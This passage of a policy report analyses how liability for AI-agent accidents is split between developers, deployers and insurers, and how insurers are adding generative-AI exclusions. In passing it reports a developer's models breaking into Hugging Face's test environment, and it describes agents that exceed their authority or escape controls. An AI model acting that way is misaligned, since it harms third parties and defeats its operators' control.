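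Strangers can't bargain with either company, since nobody knows who they will be until the accident happens. If neither the developer nor the deployer has to pay for harm to strangers, neither gains anything from a precaution that protects them. Once the law makes either company pay, the two have a reason to work out who can prevent the harm more cheaply. It therefore matters a great deal that one of them is liable to strangers, but it matters less which one if they can make good contracts with each other.

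Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, similarly favor giving developers, users and intermediaries wide freedom to allocate liability by contract, except for harm to third parties. They also warn that mandatory insurance cannot replace liability, because without liability the insurance would no longer track the risk.

### When the liable firm cannot pay

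The examples so far have assumed that the liable party can pay. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages it might owe. Suppose an uninsured developer has $1 billion in assets and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, so halving the chance is worth $5 million a year to society. But the developer can lose at most $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year, and halving the chance saves it only $0.5 million. It would therefore reject a precaution that halved the chance for $2 million a year, even though the precaution would be worth $5 million to society.

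More generally, a firm with assets A that might cause a larger loss L will value a lower chance of disaster at only A/L of its worth to society, which here is a tenth. The firm has even less reason to limit the size of a disaster. A containment system that cut the loss from $10 billion to $5 billion would also be worth $5 million a year to society, but nothing to the developer, which would go bankrupt either way. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes this point in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* and concludes that ordinary damages cannot control risks too large to insure.

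Weil proposes punitive damages instead, which a court could award after a smaller accident, while the company can still pay. Suppose that the same weakness in the developer's systems also has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing a near miss, and that a court would then add $900 million to the award. The expected cost of the extra award is $9 million a year, which is the part of the $10 million that the developer would otherwise avoid paying. Halving the chances of both the disaster and the near miss would now save the developer $5 million a year, the same as it saves society. An American court would struggle to award so much, because the Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages will rarely be constitutional at ten or more times the compensation, and a near miss may involve very little compensation. The court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen.

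Deployers and users are more likely than large developers to be judgment-proof (unable to pay for the harm they cause), and at much smaller losses. Suppose one of the 1,000 deployers has only $100,000. A spending cap that cut its liability from $500,000 to $250,000 would save it nothing, because it would lose its $100,000 either way. Insurance can restore the incentive to use a cap, because an insurer that had to pay the whole loss could charge the deployer about $5,000 less with a cap. But a firm with so little to lose has little reason to buy the policy, which is one argument for making cover compulsory.

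The problem is worst for deliberate misuse. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) predicts that liability for misuse will fall on the user, but terrorists who used an AI system to build a weapon would not have the assets to pay, and a lawsuit would not deter them. Any compensation for their victims would have to come from the developer, the deployer or the government. (Some of the paper's co-authors work for the insurance group Aioi Nissay Dowa.)

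### Developer alone or deployer alone

The table compares liability rules for the 1,000 deployers, assuming that the victims are strangers, every company can pay, courts judge carelessness correctly, and the developer and deployers do not bargain.

| Who pays the victims | Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
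| Developer only | Retraining | $2 million | $5 million | $7 million |
| Deployers only | Caps | $0.5 million | $5 million | $5.5 million |
| Half each, regardless of fault | Caps | $0.5 million | $5 million | $5.5 million |
| Whoever was careless | Retraining and caps | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $5 million |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law for the general lesson that, where several parties can each reduce the harm, a party with no exposure to the loss has an incentive to spend too little on prevention. If every loss were split in half, the deployers would still set caps, but the developer would not retrain the model, because it would have to spend $2 million to save $1.25 million. In this example, the only fixed split under which both precautions break even is 80 per cent for the developer and 20 per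 cent for the deployer, and no legislature would know enough to choose it.

In the table, making deployers liable costs less than making the developer liable, but contracts can reverse that ranking. If the developer bears the losses, it can require every customer to set a cap, or build one into the product. Deployers cannot retrain the model themselves, so if they bear the losses, they would have to persuade the developer to do it.

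In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout reviews earlier research and sees a growing consensus that developers are usually the cheapest cost avoiders. David Vladeck argued in 2014 that the companies that create AI systems are better able to absorb or spread the cost, and that strict liability would make the law more predictable and reduce litigation. Miriam Buiten, Alexandre de Streel and Martin Peitz compare liability rules by their effect on total welfare. They find that an AI system's operator can do less to prevent harm as the system becomes more autonomous, or as the gap widens between what the developer and the operator know about it. Both trends favour developer liability, though the three researchers are unsure how much it would slow the adoption of safer technology.

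Weil would hold developers of the most advanced systems strictly liable, as US law holds people who keep wild animals or blast with dynamite. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil and colleagues divide accidents by cause. They expect the developer or provider to be liable when a system is not capable enough for its task or pursues goals that conflict with the user's. The user may also be liable if it knew or should have known the limits of the system it relied on.

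These conclusions rest on models and analogies, not on measurements of what precautions cost. They are most convincing for flaws inside the model, which only the developer can study or repair, and less convincing for decisions about access. The stroke patient's hospital knew which drugs were essential to its wards, so it was better placed than the developer to decide whether an agent should be able to cancel an order for them.

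*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that making the deployer or user liable for an agent's harm deters nothing when they could not practicably have prevented it. This is slightly overstated, because a deployer that can't supervise its agent any better can still use it for fewer tasks, and liability gives it a reason to. But the effect may be small if the agent is useful and the deployer has few assets.

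Making professionals liable for harm from an AI system they use also changes how the developer designs it, sometimes in unhelpful ways. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models a physician deciding when to rely on an AI tool and a firm deciding how to design it. The physician is liable if the tool works less well for disadvantaged patients and relying on it leads to the wrong treatment for one of them. Depending on how strongly this liability influences the firm's design, physicians may use the tool too much when liability is low, too little when it is moderate, and too much again when it is high. A rule meant to protect disadvantaged patients can therefore reduce their access to AI.

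The two allocations also create different needs for insurance. A deployer with a 1-in-50 chance each year of losing $500,000 has good reason to buy a policy. A developer liable for all 1,000 deployers would expect about 20 losses a year, costing $10 million, and could probably pay for them out of revenue. Weil and colleagues expect a similar change with self-driving cars, since manufacturers are better able than individual drivers to carry their own risk. The AI developer would want insurance mainly against a year in which one flaw caused losses for many customers at once.

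### Shares by fault

Dividing the loss by fault gives the best result in the table because each company can escape liability by taking the precautions that are worth taking. A deployer that sets a cap has behaved reasonably and owes nothing. If the developer has not retrained the model, it owes the remaining $5 million, so it will spend the $2 million to retrain it. Neither company is then careless, and the victims bear the last $2.5 million of losses themselves. A legislature could shift those losses to the developer without changing anyone's incentives by making the developer strictly liable except where the deployer was careless.

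This depends on the court knowing which precautions were reasonable. If victims can never prove that the developer should have retrained the model, the developer has no reason to retrain it, and the result is the same as if only the deployers were liable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes how current rules can go wrong in this way, by exposing the person who approves an agent's last step to liability but not the designer of the memory or retrieval component that caused the error.

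Some lawmakers have chosen to divide liability by fault anyway. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that a 2026 Colorado law divides liability between developers and deployers by relative fault in discrimination cases over decisions that automated systems materially influenced. The study tests whether mock jurors adjust percentages of fault to get the legal result they want. Many states have thresholds that would give jurors a reason to do this. In a state where a defendant with at least 51 per cent of the fault is liable for the whole loss, a developer whose co-defendant is bankrupt would owe $2.5 million of a $5 million loss if found 50 per cent at fault, but all $5 million if found 51 per cent at fault.

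Some evidence from real trials suggests that such thresholds affect verdicts. In research the study cites, Best and Donohue compared states where victims who bear at least 51 per cent of the fault lose all compensation with states that have no such bar. Juries in the states with the bar were less likely to put a victim's share above half. The study also cites work by Hans that found no support for the simple theory that juries punish corporations because they have deep pockets. An insurer pricing cover under this rule would therefore have to predict how jurors respond to the rules as well as who was careless.

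### An insurer that pays first

One insurer can pay victims immediately and then recover the money from whoever was responsible, so victims need not wait while companies argue about fault. Britain adopted this approach for self-driving vehicles in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. According to *Automated vehicles* (2022), Part 1 of the Act makes the insurer liable for deaths, injuries and most damage to other property when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove that the vehicle was defective or that anyone was careless. The person in the driver's seat can claim too, unless the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when that wasn't appropriate. Other victims who were partly to blame receive less, as they would in an ordinary claim.

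The Act also gives owners a reason to look after the software. It lets a policy exclude or limit payment to an insured person who made prohibited changes to the software, or who failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. If the accident injures a stranger, the insurer must still pay, but it can recover the money from the insured person to the extent the policy allows.

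After the insurer settles, anyone else who was liable to the victim becomes liable to the insurer. The insurer could pursue the manufacturer over a defect, for example, or another driver who helped cause the crash, but it cannot recover more than they would have owed the victim. So the Act makes compensation much easier to get but doesn't expand the manufacturer's liability. If the insurer cannot prove a defect, the loss stays with the insurer and its policyholders.

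The rule has been in force since 21 April 2021, but it applies only to vehicles the government lists as self-driving. In May 2026 the official page, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), still listed none. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London that September, but every car has a licensed driver who remains legally responsible for the journey. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported that no operator in London had completed the first stage of the permit process for driverless services. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted that no European city yet had a fully driverless passenger service.

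The first real claims may come from a government pilot scheme, which opened to applications in May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Under the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), applicants' vehicles must be on the list and their insurance must cover the insurer's liability under the 2018 Act. The remaining parts of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, due to take effect in late 2027, will replace the list with a system of authorisations but keep the insurer's direct liability, according to HCR Law's *Introduction of driverless vehicles* (2026). Five years after the rule took effect, there is still no record of what it costs or how often insurers recover from manufacturers.

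A similar rule would help the stroke patient. The hospital's insurer would pay the $5 million and then decide whether to sue the developer. An insurer is better equipped to sue than a patient is, because it can hire engineers and compare claims from many hospitals. It might also have more influence over the developer before an accident. Without caps, retraining saves one deployer only $5,000 a year, but it would save an insurer that covered 400 of the 1,000 deployers $2 million a year, which is the full cost of retraining.

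*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes such a system for AI agents in general. Every agent would carry liability insurance, and the insurer would pay for the harm and then recover the money from the agent's sponsor, its auditors or security the agent had posted. This is easier with cars, because they are registered, their owners already have to insure them, and it is fairly clear when one is driving itself. A business might run thousands of short-lived agents under several vendors' software, and two insurers could easily disagree over whose agent caused a loss. The British rule also excludes purely financial losses, which are the kind that agents that place orders would mostly cause.

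### Leaving the loss to victims' own insurance

The law could also leave losses with the people and businesses that suffer them, who would rely on their own health, disability, property or cyber insurance. This is often the cheapest way to compensate victims, since a health insurer pays for a stroke without asking who caused it. But it does little to prevent harm. Kyle Logue, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that health and disability insurers do not adjust premiums for a customer's exposure to AI products, so customers save nothing by avoiding dangerous ones.

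Health insurers have less reason to demand safer products than their size suggests. *Strengthening the Power of Health Care Insurers to Regulate Medical Device Risks* finds that they bear well under half the total cost of product accidents, partly because they expect to recover some of what they pay through successful lawsuits. It proposes that manufacturers pay damages on proof of causation alone.

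Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that strict liability of this kind could leave the public worse off. Many scholars think companies that sell AI should pay for every injury it causes, because victims will rarely be able to prove carelessness or a defect in an opaque system. Geistfeld objects that many victims already have health insurance. If the seller's liability insurance covers the same injuries, customers pay for cover twice, in their health premiums and in the price of the product.

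The size of this effect depends on overheads. Suppose an AI product causes injuries that cost $100 a year per customer, of which health insurers already pay $60, and the liability system spends 50 cents on lawyers and administration for every dollar it pays to victims. Strict liability would add $150 to the price, and $90 of that would buy cover the customer already had. If the rule prevented a fifth of the injuries, the duplicate cover would still cost $72, while the injuries avoided would have cost $20. Strict liability would also cover losses that health insurance leaves out, such as lost earnings, but on these figures customers might reasonably prefer to do without strict liability.

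If health insurers recovered their money, they would get back $48 of the $72. If they passed all of that on through lower premiums, the duplication would cost customers only the $24 of overhead. That is close to the $20 gain in safety, so a slightly cheaper legal process or a slightly larger fall in injuries would make the gain exceed the cost. In practice health insurers recover only part of what they pay, so the duplication probably costs customers between $24 and $72.

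Logue would cut the overhead by replacing lawsuits over physical injuries with a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation. Manufacturers and deployers would pay fixed benefits regardless of fault, and an agency would decide the claims. He amends Calabresi's test to look for the cheapest "deterrable" cost avoider, since charging someone who won't respond achieves little. He argues that companies respond to costs, while consumers misjudge risks and pay the same health premium however they behave. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey predict that fears that AI liability is uninsurable will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They may be right, but Geistfeld objects that the cover would cost too much for what it adds, which could be true even if insurers were happy to sell it.

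Geistfeld's argument is strongest for injured customers with good health insurance, and weaker for strangers. A stranger may never have bought the product, so a lower price does not make up for going without compensation. Health insurance also does not cover business losses such as those Hugging Face suffered from a break-in. Some businesses have cyber policies that would overlap with a developer's liability cover, but others have no such policy.

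Logue would not extend no-fault liability to financial advice. He argues that an AI adviser should pay for careless or disloyal advice and for failing to carry out instructions, but not for a market decline, which hits every client at once and which no insurer can spread. The ordering agents fall between his two categories. Their losses are financial, but one deployer's bad order is usually unrelated to another's. An insurer could therefore cover these losses much as it covers injuries, unless a faulty update made all 1,000 agents place bad orders in the same week.

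## What will insurers cover now, and what do they exclude?

A deployer whose ordering agent makes a $500,000 mistake will first check the insurance it already has. Insurers drafted most business policies without AI in mind, so the policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude an AI system's mistakes, which the industry calls "silent" cover. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) finds it in professional, public liability, cyber and directors' policies. Silent cover usually favors the policyholder, because a policy that covers bodily injury should pay whether a person or a program caused the injury, unless an exclusion applies.

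Insurers may therefore be carrying risks they never charged for. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report from Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, describes insurers' exposure to agents as largely unpriced. It puts more than 90 per cent of that exposure in silent cover, according to Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC sells the explicit cover that would replace the silent kind, but the reinsurance broker Lockton Re also concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks, as CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports. (CSIS is a think tank in Washington.)

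### Which existing policies might pay

General liability insurance covers bodily injury, damage to physical property, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and some copyright claims over advertisements. If the stroke patient sued the developer of the purchasing agent, the developer might claim on this policy. The hospital would normally turn to its medical malpractice cover instead. General liability does not cover purely financial losses, and the standard US form does not count electronic data as property, so it would be little help to a developer whose agent deleted a client's records.

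Technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O) fills much of that gap. Technology companies buy it to cover financial losses that customers suffer when a product or service fails. It often excludes bodily injury because insurers assume the company also has general liability cover.

Cyber insurance pays for a policyholder's own costs after an intrusion or data breach, and for claims by people whose data leaked. In *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, the law firm Fenwick considers it the most stable source of AI cover for now, but warns that insurers did not design it for liability for what an AI system produces. CSIS reports that after the 2026 break-ins, a review with input from about 700 security chiefs advised them to check how their cyber and tech E&O policies define a "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does.

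Directors' and officers' insurance (D&O) covers claims that executives misled investors or managed the company badly. It could pay if shareholders sued over exaggerated statements about a company's AI, but it would not compensate a patient harmed by the AI. Separate employment policies cover discrimination claims like the one over Workday's applicant-screening software.

The same AI failure can fall under different policies depending on how the victim's lawyer describes it. Fenwick calls this "classification risk". A company with several policies may still find that each insurer says another should cover the loss, or that each policy has an AI exclusion.

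If Hugging Face had sued OpenAI for its costs from the test-environment break-ins, none of these policies would clearly have covered the claim. General liability would probably have paid nothing, because the intrusion injured nobody and damaged no physical property. Tech E&O mainly covers services to customers, and Hugging Face was a third party. Cyber policies often cover claims that the policyholder's network was the source of an attack on others, but insurers designed that cover for companies whose systems hackers had hijacked. Courts would have to decide whether it extends to a developer whose own models did the hacking.

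In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business insurance and marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Each kind of policy covers only a few kinds of harm, so a similar chart for most other hazards would also show little coverage. CSIS therefore overstates what the chart can show when it presents it as a picture of insurers' retreat. The combinations that remained available are more informative: bodily injury and property damage under general and product liability, privacy breaches under cyber, and hiring discrimination under employment policies. The new exclusions directly threaten the coverage for bodily injury and property damage.

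### The standard exclusions of January 2026

Most US general liability insurers base their policies on forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) prints the full wording.

| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
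|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

CG 35 08 changes a policy that covers harm from goods a company has sold or work it has finished, such as a balcony that collapses after the builder's job ends. For a developer whose only product is a language model, CG 40 47 or CG 35 08 would remove most of the reason to buy the policy.

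All three forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create "content or responses". They list text, images, audio, video and code only as examples. An agent built on a language model easily fits this definition, because it acts by writing text and code. The word "responses" could extend the definition further. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted vision system that passes thousands of defective products on a production line. The system writes nothing, but an insurer could argue that each "pass" is a response.

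Some insurers are removing doubt about whether their policy wording applies to AI agents. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big I, the trade association for independent insurance agents, reports that a growing number of filings name autonomous agents in their definitions. ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for agentic AI, according to CSIS. A policyholder might argue that ISO would not need new forms if the January wording already applied to every agent.

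Policyholders with older policies have a better argument for cover. PropertyCasualty360 says the exclusion forms clarify that general liability insurance was never written with generative AI in mind, but also that adding them will generally reduce cover, because earlier policies did not specifically exclude AI. Adding an exclusion can reduce cover only if the older policies provided some.

### How far "arising out of" reaches

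The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. Courts in many states interpret that phrase to require only some causal connection, which is easier to prove than causation in a negligence case, so an exclusion can apply even if AI was not the main cause of the harm. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, says a builder who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover if that estimate contributed to a later claim (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*).

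Suppose a builder uses a language model to estimate the load a balcony must bear, and the crew then fits the wrong bolts. The balcony falls and injures a guest. If the estimate was correct, the builder has a good case for cover, because the AI did not contribute to the fall. If the estimate was too low, the insurer could refuse to pay even though the bolts were the main cause. The builder might have had better cover if an employee had made the same estimate by hand.

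Courts also interpret exclusions narrowly and expect insurers to draft them clearly, as Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* points out from the policyholder's side. These two principles conflict, and states differ on which prevails. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Carrier Management that there was not yet a bellwether case on AI exclusions.

Some insurers have gone further than ISO. W.R. Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion that applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI in policies for directors' liability, errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability. The insurer could therefore refuse a claim because the victim's complaint alleges AI use, even if the company used none. Berkley's definition of AI includes systems that infer predictions or recommendations from data. The legal blog Policyholder Pulse observes that, read literally, this could include tools companies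 have used for years. The insurer Hamilton has excluded claims "in any way involving" generative AI.

Brokers, who buy insurance for their clients, dislike such wording. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October 2026 that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer argued that where AI merely changes an existing risk, nobody will be able to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. That objection grows stronger as AI spreads, because once most companies use AI to write emails, plan work and check designs, an insurer could find some use of AI in the events leading up to almost any accident.

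### Filings, approvals and exclusions in force

An AI exclusion affects a policyholder only if the insurer adds it to that policyholder's contract. In most cases the insurer must first file the wording with state regulators, and some states require approval before it can be used. The insurer can then add the exclusion to new policies and renewals, but doesn't have to.

In April 2026, The Information's *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage* reported that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of requests by large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI-related damages. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The percentage measures requests, not insurers or policies, so a large insurer that files through several subsidiaries in many states is counted many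 times.

Trades Coverage searched state filings up to 31 July 2026 and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 (58 per cent) were in force, which means only that the insurer may use the wording. One record could apply to 100,000 policies or to none, but the headline of *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) treats the 2,369 records as policies.

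Insurers do not always use the AI exclusions they are permitted to use. CSIS reports that AIG filed for an exclusion and then said it had no current plans to implement it. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Carrier Management that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. McMullin expects rapid adoption, but she also sees reasons for insurers to hesitate, since a company that uses AI everywhere may switch to an insurer with a narrower exclusion. Marsh's Doyle says there have been very few claims so far, which makes it easier for an insurer to wait.

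Filing records also omit some exclusions and reductions in cover. Surplus lines insurers, which take on risks that ordinary insurers decline, generally do not need state approval for their wording, and some already exclude AI. Other insurers change a definition or add a sublimit, a lower cap that applies only to AI losses. A company with $10 million of cyber cover might then have only $500,000 for an AI incident, even though its policy has no clause headed "exclusion". Some insurers in Britain are instead adding explicit AI cover to their main commercial policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

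### Policies written for AI

A small market now sells cover that names AI. The products differ in what the policyholder must show to be paid.

| Seller | Intended buyer | What triggers payment |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A company with a specific AI system to insure | The system's measured performance falls below an agreed level |
| Armilla | Businesses that depend on AI systems | Underperformance, false or inaccurate output, or regulatory violations |
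| AIUC | Companies with AI agents, such as the voice company ElevenLabs | Losses caused by the insured agents |
| Testudo | Medium and large companies that use vendors' generative AI | A legal claim made during the policy year |
| CFC | Buyers of seven of its existing products | A loss under the ordinary policy, which now names AI |
| Cowbell | Small US businesses that use agents | An "AI Incident", as the policy defines it |

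Munich Re's cover, on sale since 2018, works like a guarantee of quality. Suppose the purchasing agent's developer insures a promise that the agent will get at least 99 per cent of cancellations right. Over three months it handles 10,000 cancellations and gets 60 wrong, one of which causes the patient's stroke. The error rate is 0.6 per cent, so the policy pays nothing. If the agent had made 150 harmless mistakes, the policy would have paid. Performance cover suits a buyer worried about many small errors, but it is a poor substitute for liability insurance against a single disastrous one.

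Testudo's policy, launched in January 2026, is closer to ordinary liability cover. Before the launch, Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* described plans to cover financial loss, libel, copyright infringement, bodily injury, property damage and leaked data. Testudo planned to turn away developers and companies that customise a foundation model to make their own application. An earlier add-on from AXA XL has almost the opposite restriction, covering companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not those that use services such as ChatGPT.

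Cowbell's policy, announced in November 2026 and on sale from 1 January 2027, is the closest match to the accidents in this report. Under the policy, an AI Incident occurs when a tool exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data, produces inaccurate or unsafe output, or escapes the business's controls. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), the first-party part can cover investigation, money lost through unapproved payments, and computing charges run up by an agent stuck in a loop. The liability part can cover bodily injury from "an autonomous digital action". If a small clinic's agent wrongly cancelled a drug order, the clinic would have a good argument for cover because the cancellation was inaccurate, even if the agent had permission to cancel orders. The announcement does not give the policy's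 limits, and much will depend on the final wording.

Insurers also differ in what they check before offering cover. Munich Re did its own evaluation of an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring the tool's performance, and the insurer Beazley asks about AI governance. Testudo promised to avoid lengthy audits, which makes its policy easier to buy but gives it less information about the buyer.

The highest limits are $25 million at Armilla and $50 million at AIUC, and CSIS puts the top of the market in that range. PYMNTS reports limits as low as $2 million, and yearly premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. CSIS contrasts these limits with lawsuits that run into billions, but most of the largest suits are against developers. A $25 million policy would cover the stroke patient's claim five times over, but a deployer whose coding agent shut down a major technology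 platform could easily exhaust it.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could raise coverage limits into the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinated.

### What cover the developers have

The best-known figure for a developer's cover, up to $300 million for OpenAI, is also disputed. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought this cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, but Dey, summarising the story for Reuters, wrote that another person put the amount significantly lower. OpenAI's cover may have changed since then.

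In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright class action by authors, five times the higher estimate of OpenAI's cover. A person quoted in the same report said Anthropic was partly using its own funds for potential settlements. The case concerned how Anthropic obtained and used books, not anything an agent did, so it is a poor guide to what an autonomous accident would cost. But one policy may have to cover both kinds of claim, and a copyright settlement could use up the limit before an accident victim sues.

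OpenAI has also considered a captive, an insurance company that it would own. A captive can set money aside for claims, and it can buy reinsurance, which ordinary companies usually cannot buy directly. Without reinsurance, OpenAI's investors would still bear the loss. CSIS calls a captive "a balance sheet partition" rather than a coverage product. It would still help victims if OpenAI's other creditors could not claim its money, which depends on how OpenAI set it up.

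Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers lack "enough capacity" for model providers. Capacity means the capital that insurers are willing to risk, so a developer cannot overcome the shortage by offering a higher premium. Kalinich worries most about a single mistake by a developer that causes thousands of losses at once.

### Who is left with the loss

Vendor contracts and insurance exclusions can both shift losses to the deployer. Standard vendor terms cap most of a developer's liability to a business customer at one year's fees. CSIS reports that even large companies often accept these terms because only a handful of vendors sell the most capable models.

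Suppose a small warehouse pays $30,000 a year for an agent that plans where to stack goods. The agent assigns a heavy load to a weak shelf, which collapses and injures a visitor, who wins a $2 million judgment against the warehouse. The warehouse's general liability policy now includes CG 40 47, so the insurer refuses to pay. The warehouse can recover at most $30,000 from the developer under their contract. If its other assets are worth $600,000, the visitor gets at most $630,000 and the warehouse goes out of business.

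Like the stroke patient, the visitor can still sue the developer for the remaining $1.37 million. CSIS correctly writes that consumers at the end of this chain have no contractual recourse against developers, but it leaves out tort claims like this one. A large developer could pay this claim out of revenue, even without insurance. But the visitor would need a lawyer willing to pay for experts to examine the system. A small developer might have the same exclusion in its own policy and no more money than the warehouse.

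If the agent had caused only financial harm, the victim would be a business with a much weaker claim than the visitor's, because US tort law often denies strangers compensation for purely financial losses. A deployer that loses its own money through a bad order can recover a year's fees at most, and it bears the rest of the loss unless it has bought first-party cover that includes AI mistakes.

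## How do moral hazard and adverse selection arise in AI insurance?

A deployer that buys cover for its agents' mistakes knows more than its insurer about which accounts the agents can reach, how carefully staff read what they approve, and what it plans to change next month. This gap makes moral hazard hard for the insurer to prevent and causes adverse selection, in which risky deployers buy the cover and safe ones find it too expensive.

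CSIS reports that, according to the Geneva Association, generative AI fails three criteria in a standard test of insurability, including one concerning the information gap between insurers and customers. CSIS also quotes a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market, in which respondents said that insurers collect little data on AI use when they write policies and cannot always tell whether a customer uses AI in its ordinary business.

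### A precaution worth $3 million

Suppose a large deployer has a 10 per cent chance each year of owing $100 million for an accident caused by its agents. Independent checks on what the agents do would cost $1 million a year and cut the chance to 7 per cent, so expected losses would fall from $10 million to $7 million. An uninsured firm that can pay its debts will buy the checks, but one with full cover at a fixed premium of $10 million will not.

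Steven Shavell worked out the theory in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979) and applied it to liability in *On Liability and Insurance* (1982). He restates the results in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000), with an example whose figures are a thousandth of those used here. If the insurer can see whether the checks are in place, it can charge $7 million with them and $10 million without them. The firm then spends $1 million on the checks to save $3 million in premiums, and keeps full cover. Any discount of more than $1 million would make the checks worthwhile for the firm.

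If the insurer can't see whether a firm buys the checks, it can leave part of each loss with the firm. The firm must bear at least a third of its losses for the checks to save it the $1 million they cost. Suppose the insurer covers $60 million of the $100 million. The checks now save the firm 3 per cent of $40 million, or $1.2 million, so the insurer can expect the firm to buy them and can set the premium at $4.2 million, which is 7 per cent of the cover. With the checks and the firm's own expected losses of $2.8 million, the total is $8 million a year, compared with $10 million for full cover. But the firm has a 7 per cent chance of having to pay $40 million. Some firms will find that too great a risk and prefer more cover with less care, as Shavell acknowledges.

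An insurer can also combine loss-sharing with a discount. If a firm bears a tenth of its losses, the checks save it $300,000, so a discount of slightly more than $700,000 would persuade it to buy them.

Ge and Zhu (2023), in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, put the same problem into a formula. An AI company starts with wealth *w*, spends *c(a)* on an amount of effort *a*, and pays a premium *π*. The insurer covers a share *ρ* of the loss *x*, which leaves the company with

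*w* − *c(a)* − *π* − (1 − *ρ*)*x*.

With full cover (*ρ* = 1), the company bears none of the loss, so it does best by choosing the cheapest level of effort. Ge and Zhu divide the loss into errors that the company could reduce, for example by collecting more training data, and uncertainty about the AI system that no effort can remove. They multiply both by the number of users. The insurer sees the total loss but not the company's effort. A year of high losses is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, and an insurer that raises the premium after such a year will sometimes charge a company more for bad luck.

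Shavell argues that selling liability insurance is socially desirable even when it reduces care. Moral hazard once seemed a good reason to forbid such insurance, and the Soviet Union did. Under strict liability, victims receive full compensation whether or not the injurer is insured, and policyholders pay for the extra accidents through their premiums. But Shavell assumes that every victim sues, that money makes up for the harm, and that the policyholder has enough assets to pay. These assumptions will often fail for AI accidents, since victims may never learn whose agent harmed them, and no award fully compensates for a stroke. Arnott and Stiglitz (1986), in *Moral Hazard and Optimal Commodity Taxation*, show that taxing some goods more than others can improve a competitive market with moral hazard. For AI, that might mean subsidising monitoring software.

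Under negligence law, a firm is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts judged care perfectly, a firm that spent $1 million on the checks would owe nothing after an accident, while a policy covering its carelessness would cost $10 million. It would buy the checks and no insurance. Shavell explains that firms buy insurance anyway because courts make mistakes and employees are sometimes careless despite good supervision. Deployers have the same reasons to insure against their agents' mistakes. Another reason is that courts have barely begun to decide what counts as reasonable care with an agent.

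### What the insurer has to see

Each remedy for moral hazard depends on the insurer being able to observe something about the AI system or the firm running it.

| Remedy | What the insurer must observe |
|---|---|
| Retention or shared loss | The size of the loss, and whether the policyholder can pay its part |
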